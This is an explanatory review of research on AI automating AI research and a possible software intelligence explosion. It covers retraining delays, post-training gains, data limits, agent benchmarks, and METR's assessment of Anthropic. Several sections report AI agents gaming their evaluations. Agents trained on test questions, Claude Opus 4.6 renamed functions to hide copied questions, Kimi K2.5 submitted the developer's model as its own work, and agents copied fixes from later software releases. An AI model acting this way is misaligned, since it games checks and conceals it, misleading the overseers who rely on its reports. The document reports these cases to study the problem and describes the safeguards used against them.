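In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies this trade-off to the growth model. He estimates that under full automation, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If the company also has to train each new generation, it must halve the training time to double the overall pace. That requires one more doubling of software, for a total of six instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

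The proportional delay is larger when progress accelerates faster. In the worked example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. Retraining adds one more doubling, which brings the total to 3.6, an increase of nearly 40%. In a very aggressive case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the total to two.

This calculation treats research and training as sequential steps. In practice, researchers keep working during a training run, which should reduce the delay. Davidson also assumes that a company can split training across its chips well enough that a run needing half the compute takes half the time. He warns that if it can't, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

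Davidson's second method is a spreadsheet simulation. It begins when a company has just trained a system that can do all of the company's research, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. In one version, better algorithms immediately make the AI researchers more productive. In the other, the company uses half its compute for research and half to keep retraining the system, and productivity rises only as that training builds up. After 60 days in this second version, each unit of new training does as much as four units did at the start, but the system's total effective training has risen only 1.6-fold, because most of it still comes from the original run.

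The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long here, compared with 20% longer in the first calculation. The first calculation assumes that companies kept shortening their training runs as progress sped up. The simulation with a 100-day run assumes that they have not shortened them, which would make sense only if full automation arrived suddenly. Davidson concludes that progress would still accelerate despite retraining, but he thinks an explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already shrunk to about a month or companies could make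 large gains without retraining.

Davidson presents this as a rough research note, and two features of the simulation could make the delay look too short. New training always adds to the old total, so the company never starts from scratch. The simulation also has no minimum generation time, which is why it can reach infinity. But part of the delay may come from giving research only half the compute, and a company could choose a different split.

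### Improving a model after pretraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways of improving a model after pretraining. It compared them by estimating the "compute-equivalent gain" of each. An improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 if the model would have needed five times as much training compute to get the same test score without it.

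One of the survey's examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain of more than 5. The table shows some of them and how much compute they took.

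| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of original training compute | Compute needed to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
| Scaffolding that lets a model act as an agent and learn from its mistakes (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times as much |
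| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

A company can put these improvements into use quickly. A new prompt or piece of scaffolding needs no training. On the chips used for a 100-day pretraining run, an improvement that needs 0.1% of the run's compute would take 2.4 hours, and one that needs 10% would take ten days. Developing and testing the improvement could take much longer, but the survey did not estimate that work.

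The amount of compute needed to run a model matters more when the supply of chips is fixed. If a technique makes every answer take 100 times as much compute, the company can run only a hundredth as many AI researchers. It might therefore use the technique to choose its next large experiment, but not for all its work.

The gains also apply only to particular tests. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. Davidson and Denain's group took its data from other researchers' papers, could often calculate only a minimum gain, and has little confidence in any single estimate.

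### Reasoning training and longer thinking

The largest later improvement of this kind came from reasoning models, which developers make by giving a pretrained model further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain by comparing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores across the GPT series and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on graduate-level science questions.

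Other pairs of models and tests gave gains of around tenfold, though the estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100. OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation as for the one before, so a tenfold gain equals about half a generation on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on. After a 100-day pretraining run, that would add less than 20 days on the same chips, if the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining.

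Some of this gain comes from letting the model think for longer before it answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without "extended thinking", so Epoch AI could estimate the effects of training and longer thinking separately. The two contributed about equally, so if the total gain were tenfold, each would account for roughly a threefold gain. But longer thinking added much more to the cost of running the model. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as much text as its predecessor. Turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20 times.

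A company with a fixed stock of chips should therefore prefer the gain from training. Longer thinking is available immediately, but using it everywhere to get a threefold compute-equivalent gain would leave far fewer AI researchers at work.

These estimates rest on little data. Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and did not account for other improvements to the algorithms. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. Performance improved most in mathematics and programming, probably because a computer can check the answers.

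GPT-5 shows what a company can do with such methods when it is short of time. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than to train its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. In its rough example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

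But post-training also takes time. Developers have to collect good data and run many experiments, and a larger model takes longer to work through each practice task. Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. The savings also apply only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

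### Lower running costs and reused weights

Reducing the compute needed for inference is the most direct way to increase the number of AI researchers. Developers can store a model's parameters with fewer digits, a technique called quantisation, or write more efficient code for running it. After checking that the model still works as well, they can switch every copy to the new version.

These savings are harder to estimate for a model that a company has already trained. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 3.2-fold yearly fall in inference compute by comparing the cheapest models available at different dates. Many of those were new models pretrained from scratch, so the figure probably overstates what a company could achieve by improving an existing one.

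OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a new version of the Codex harness (the scaffolding around the company's coding agent) and a more efficient model together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure does not separate the gain from scaffolding from the gain from the new model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* followed 75 days later, in November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If the lower cost came entirely from using less compute, the same chips could do more than three times as much of this work. The gap between the releases is shorter than a three-month training run, but this does not show that OpenAI reused the earlier model, because it could have begun pretraining the new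 model before releasing the earlier one.

Reusing a model means starting from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and training it further. The company keeps the benefit of the original training and can use the improved version as soon as the extra training is finished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a plausible example. Anthropic described it as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and released it about four months after the version Epoch AI compared it with. Epoch AI estimated that its compute-equivalent gain was roughly threefold, even without extended thinking.

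Some improvements cannot be added to a model that has already been trained. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was the largest single gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, and a company could not have made it by training an existing LSTM further. An automated workforce that never pretrained a new model could not use improvements of this kind.

### Whether gains run out without a new base model

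Improvements to a fixed model can build on one another. In the 2023 survey, further training on cleaned scientific text gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67 in mathematics. When researchers also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, the gain rose to more than 2,000, though running the model took over 64 times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues expected developers to keep finding new improvements and combinations, but did not know how large the total gain could get.

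They also found that many improvements work only when the model is large enough. For instance, step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. A better base model can therefore make existing techniques more valuable, and a company that stopped pretraining would lose this benefit.

Ord expects the fastest loops to run out soonest. An AI agent might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, whereas improving pretraining takes months, but scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. He thinks an agent that kept redesigning its scaffolding around the same model would make some progress and then stall. He did not test this judgement, but it fits his theorem, under which a loop can become extremely short and still fail the boundlessness condition if its gains add up to a finite total.

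Reinforcement learning has more room to improve, but some of its recent progress came from using more compute. Epoch AI reports an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Before reasoning models, post-training typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so two tenfold increases, or eight months at that rate, would make the two equal. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast that growth would slow at around that point to about fourfold a year, in line with total training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, a company could expand reinforcement learning only by taking chips from other uses. Beyond that, gains would have to come from better methods or better practice tasks.

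OpenAI kept investing in pretraining after GPT-5. Epoch AI had predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets" on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. This suggests that the company still saw large gains in a better base model. It is weaker evidence about a software-only explosion, because OpenAI's supply of chips was growing.

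In Chan and colleagues' worked example, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings of software quality, a total gain of roughly 360-fold. A tenfold gain, like the one from early reasoning models, would provide 3.3 of those doublings if it improved AI research as much as it improved test scores. A company would then need two or three advances of that size to reach 8.5 doublings without a new base model.

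It could do both at once, though, pretraining the next model on some of its chips while the AI researchers running on the rest kept improving the current one. Faster post-training would then bring improvements in the months between base models, and the wait for pretraining would matter most if those gains ran out before the next base model was ready.

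## Data limits and the spread of gains beyond AI research

Post-training requires examples and practice tasks as well as chips, and AI companies have bought many of those examples and tasks from people. Sceptics doubt that automated researchers could get enough good data to keep improving their models. The supply of human text is limited, and companies may already have made the easiest gains by the time AI takes over the research. AI can most easily make its own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers, so a feedback loop of AI improving AI might also improve its abilities in those fields, while its other abilities improve less.

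### How much progress came from data

Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of this improvement comes from better data. One of his examples is the Chinese model Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 although the two have almost the same design. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers also trained it on huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

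Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI also suggests that better data might explain rapid gains in AI efficiency. Ho estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. Ho is not fully convinced that data explains it, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

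Millidge writes from experience and offers no detailed measurements. As a direct test, he suggests training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each of those years, using the same amount of compute every time.

### Human text and training environments

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast by Pablo Villalobos and others that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. They add that people may struggle to provide useful demonstrations for AI systems that outperform humans.

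A shortage of text would matter less if models learned more from each page. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Ho and co-authors that most algorithmic progress has helped models do this. They think companies can gain from better filtering of pretraining data only once. Post-training data looks easier to expand, and AI systems could help produce it.

Much of that data now comes from training environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a folder of code or a copy of a travel website. A model attempts tasks in the environment, and a grader, usually automatic, scores the results. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment startups for Epoch AI in 2026 and collected these prices.

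| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| Compute to train a model on one task | About $2,400 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

Spending on environments is large but smaller than spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but that figure includes more than environments.

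Companies also have to keep replacing the tasks they train models on. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because reinforcement learning works by comparing better and worse attempts. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. An automated workforce that improved its models quickly would therefore need new tasks sooner.

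### Whether the easy gains will be gone

A reader who commented on Epoch AI's essay gave this as one of the main reasons not to expect a software-only explosion. The reader argued that by the time AI automates its own research, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of knowledge work. Companies have so far overcome each slowdown by finding a new source of gains, moving from pretraining to human feedback, then to environments and longer thinking, but several of these sources are approaching diminishing returns.

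In the growth model, this would mean historical estimates of r are too high, but it would rule out an explosion only if the true value were below 1. Ho thinks better training environments alone might produce an explosion, though he does not know how much progress they could bring.

Automated researchers would have to be good at building environments, and the interviews suggest this is difficult. One founder said finding experts to write tasks was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher complained that many people use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Another worried about contractors secretly using language models to do their work. These complaints date from early 2026, and better models may have since solved some of the problems.

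Cheaper tasks would also bring limited savings, because developers would still have to pay for the compute to train on them. At the prices in the table, a task and its training compute together cost $2,600 to $4,400. If AI workers produced the tasks for free, that total would fall by only 8% to 45%. With a fixed stock of chips, AI workers would also have to make each task more useful.

In reply to the data objection, Chan and colleagues argue that AI research can generate its own feedback. An AI agent can change a training method, run it, and measure whether the resulting model is better. AI companies also have more data about their own work, and more expertise in it, than anyone else. They would therefore depend less on outside experts for training data about AI research than for data about medicine or law.

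This also answers part of Millidge's case. He argues that the need for so many expert examples shows that models still lack something essential about learning, and that having experts cover every human skill would be slow, expensive and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. But the loop could start if AI learned only the skills that AI research requires. Other skills might still depend on human experts.

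### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by dividing AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the loop could keep accelerating even if broad capabilities lagged behind.

Let ε be the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, including the effect of the better AI researchers they produce. Let s measure whether more efficient algorithms are becoming more or less useful for broad capabilities. If s is −0.3, each 1% rise in efficiency reduces by 0.3% the amount that a further 1% would add to broad capabilities. The conditions for acceleration are:

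- **Algorithmic efficiency:** ε > 1
- **Broad capabilities:** ε + s > 1

If ε is 1.2 and s is −0.3, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 15% each time efficiency doubles. But each further gain then adds about 19% less to broad capabilities, so their growth rate drops by about 7%. An AI company's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its models' progress at most other work slowed.

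Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI might surpass people at improving algorithms before it has the data to surpass them in other areas. The researchers say that dividing capabilities sharply into these two kinds is a strong simplification. The abilities that improve quickly would probably include much of mathematics and programming, which are also valuable outside AI research.

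The loop could also stall if AI research itself needs broad abilities. AI systems might keep improving on benchmarks but remain poor at finding major breakthroughs or judging which questions matter. Progress would slow once the remaining gains depended on those abilities, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

A narrow loop might remove this obstacle by itself. While trying to raise a benchmark score, an AI system could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning during use. A system using that algorithm would need much less training data in every field. There is little evidence on how readily narrow gains spread. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. Ho observes that models generalise beyond their benchmarks to some extent.

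### Quick checks and slow trials

Which fields move ahead and which lag may depend largely on how quickly AI can find out whether it is right. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and automated tests can check new code, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the successful ones without waiting for a person.

In biology, researchers often have to grow cells, treat animals or follow patients. If a test takes one minute on a computer, an AI system can run 1,440 in a day, using each result to plan the next. If it takes six weeks in a laboratory, only eight rounds fit into a year. More AI scientists could design better experiments and run more of them side by side, but they could not make the cells grow faster. Chan and colleagues point out that laboratory results are also noisier and more expensive. They conclude that AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and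 hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help AI research most where ideas can be tested quickly and with little compute, such as making a model run more efficiently or finding better ways to prompt it. Testing a new model architecture takes more time and compute because it may require large training runs.

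The quickest measurements can also miss what developers care about. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, helps forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to write code and solve science problems. An automated researcher that only tried to reduce this loss would not learn how well reinforcement learning had worked.

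A model can also pass an automatic check without doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. In a coding environment, it might look up a later version of the program where the bug is already fixed. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it took many rounds of revision. Automated researchers could have the same problem in their own experiments and develop methods that raise test scores without making models better at research.

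### What the record in mathematics shows

Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve where its work can be checked reliably. In 2024 models could solve hardly any high-school competition problems. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel (2026) treats this record as a preview of what will happen to AI research in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

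Patel accepts that progress has been concentrated in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, and quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that ability. Patel argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want new concepts and a deeper understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes models cheaper or smarter. AI could make a lot of progress on that question through persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas. As an example, he cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

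The example is weaker than it looks, because the connection between ideas is much easier to see after someone has combined them. A famous conjecture also gives an AI system a fixed question, and a correct proof stays correct, whereas a training method that works in a small experiment can fail in a large one. Results in mathematics are therefore good evidence that AI could master the well-defined parts of AI research, but weak evidence that it could choose a research programme.

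Results on less structured work are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. These tasks have known solutions, so being able to check an answer is evidently not always enough. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study by Trehan and Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

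AI's judgement is improving, though. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

Decisions about which experiments to run can become training data, because the result of an experiment eventually shows whether it was worth running. A company could train models to predict the outcomes of its own past experiments. It would have far fewer examples of decisions about which research programme to pursue, and might wait months or years to learn whether each decision was right.

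## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

Researchers can test parts of the loop directly by giving an AI system a research task, a fixed budget and a score to improve. In 2024, METR researchers introduced an early example, RE-Bench, to compare AI agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning problems. Newer tests cover more of the research process, from speeding up a training run to writing a paper. None of them tests the whole loop, because the agents never benefit from the improvements they find.

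### Speeding up the training of a small model

In the test that most resembles a small-scale software-only loop, an AI system tries to train a small model faster on the same chips. This measures how effectively AI labour improves training efficiency.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold, which implies that the starting code left a lot of room for improvement.

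The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up made in 82 steps. METR (2026) estimates that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human labour, costing roughly $2,500. At that rate, the whole speed-up took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that most of the time went into ideas that failed.

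AI agents used to struggle even to repeat these gains. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave them the code behind one record and asked them to reproduce the next. With hints, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up. In July 2026 METR reported spending more than $10,000 on six AI models that tried to find new improvements. It estimated that agents became more expensive than people after at most $3,000 of spending.

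Agents did better in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They could change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training) and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the number of steps to 2,930, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990.

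The human record on a later Prime Intellect leaderboard is 2,600 steps, and none of the AI models has matched it. The table shows how much of the gap to that record the leading models closed, measured from a 3,290-step starting point.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by best result | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
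| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

All five models had diminishing returns to effort. Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in one day and took almost eight more days to close another 41%. This slowdown is not evidence against an explosion, because progress by a fixed workforce slows even if r is above 1, and the workforce in this test did not grow when the models found ways to train a small model in fewer steps.

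In August 2026, public evidence showed little overall effect of AI on this kind of work. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks seven optimisation problems, including NanoGPT, the chess program Stockfish and the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. METR found no clear acceleration in any of them, though it noted that AI companies may be keeping discoveries private.

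METR (2026) considers the speedrun useful because it resembles real pretraining research and has a long record of human contributions. But that record leaves out failed attempts, and a trick that helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger.

### Post-training a small model

Other tests measure whether agents can turn a pretrained model into a more capable one, which is how a company could improve its AI researchers between pretraining runs. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, a test to improve its score on, and ten hours on a single H100 chip. The agents could search the web but had to write all the training code and find the data themselves. The experiment was repeated for every combination of four such models and seven tests.

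The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average score of 23.2%. The models scored 7.5% before any post-training, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Agents improved quickly, as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, scored 9.9%. But the models without post-training scored 18.1% when they saw a few worked examples first, so much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

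Agents sometimes beat a model's developers at training it for a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things.

Giving agents more time helped only up to a point. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for the full ten hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before using ten.

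Seven months later, *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a harder task with a much larger budget. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 worked as a team for 104 hours, each with eight chips, to make one small Qwen3 model better at six kinds of task at once. They raised its average score from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the developer's own instruction-following version. On a second set of tests that the agents did not know about, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. The experiment cost about $11,800.

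The agents therefore matched a professional team's product, but Zhou and colleagues had given them starter code and reliable tools for running experiments, and stronger AI models had written much of the public training data. The developer's reasoning version of the same model still scored much higher, at 80.5.

Gains shrank here too. The agents' best score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. All four agents chose the same collection of reasoning examples within the first hour, and in the last two days they were merging and refining closely related models without adding new data. This result fits Trammell's concern that copies of one model share blind spots.

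How the agents spent their time also bears on the argument about compute. They spent 87% of it waiting for training runs and evaluations to finish and less than 4% reasoning, while the chips almost never sat idle waiting for an agent. Faster thinking would therefore have saved hardly any time. To finish much sooner on the same chips, the agents would have had to choose better experiments or run ones that needed less compute.

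### Proposing, choosing and completing research

In a test that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents also had to come up with the ideas. They worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem from AI safety research. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

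The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings, so the test covers most of the research cycle. People chose the problem and how to score it. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people would in a normal week, though a company with plenty of AI labour could easily supply those hours. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

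Chan and colleagues report that an automated system described in *Nature* in March 2026 came up with its own research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This test measures the system's work against the standard that reviewers apply to human work. Passing shows that a system can complete every stage of research at least once, but a workshop paper does not have to contain anything that improves AI.

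Choosing what to test is a separate skill. It matters more when chips are scarce, because a researcher who can predict that an idea will fail does not have to use compute to test it. Chan and colleagues claim that AI can sometimes make such predictions better than experts, based on a 2025 study by Jiaxin Wen and others.

Anthropic tested a similar skill and found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time. Anthropic chose 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had just taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged whose next step was better. The test is useful for comparing one Claude model with another, but it does not show that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

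### How much AI speeds up developers

While people still do part of the research, the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much more they get done with AI. METR has tried to measure this for programming with randomised trials. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

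Fortune reported that the first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. They expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The tools tested are now far out of date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

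The true effect was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and two hours with AI, which would have shown a tenfold gain. Others ran several agents at once, which made their recorded time for each task unreliable.

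METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial can no longer measure by how much. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Even a perfect trial would cover only the programming part of AI research, and open-source developers may gain more or less from AI than researchers at an AI company do.

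### From scored tasks to a research programme

Agents can raise their scores on these tests without doing better research. In PostTrainBench, an automated judge found agents training models on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which performed best, also had the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in copied questions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. Rank and colleagues gave such runs the untrained model's score, so the cheating they caught did not raise the published results.

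Keeping a second set of tests secret is one safeguard against undetected cheating. Zhou and colleagues did this, and their agents' gains held up on the secret tests.

Even honest work can pass an automatic check and still be unusable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models. They also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and rejected about a third of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the AI changes were badly written, and others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem.

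The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the models could respond to criticism as a human developer would. Newer models still have trouble with more demanding work. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest "tasteful solve rate", 39.3%, on a set of senior-level programming tasks. Snorkel removed five tasks from the scoring after it found agents copying fixes from later releases of the software.

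A research programme also requires people or agents to carry lessons from one problem to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) points out that existing tests mostly measure progress within a single problem, and proposes measuring whether experience on one machine-learning task gives agents a better start or a faster search on another. The Athanor agents learned from one another over four days and wrote rules for their teammates about which training methods worked. But people had chosen the agents' goal, written the tests and built the tools. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents could next take over writing the tests and building the tools.

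## Evidence of acceleration inside AI companies

If AI systems are already helping to build better ones, the companies that use them most should be improving their models faster than before. Outsiders can see only part of any such speedup, because companies keep their research data private and use new models internally before releasing them. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR look for it directly from inside the company.

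### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods and findings.

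METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the index's growth since October 2025 with that between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could include models Anthropic never released because METR knew when each one had become available to most Anthropic employees. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

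| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

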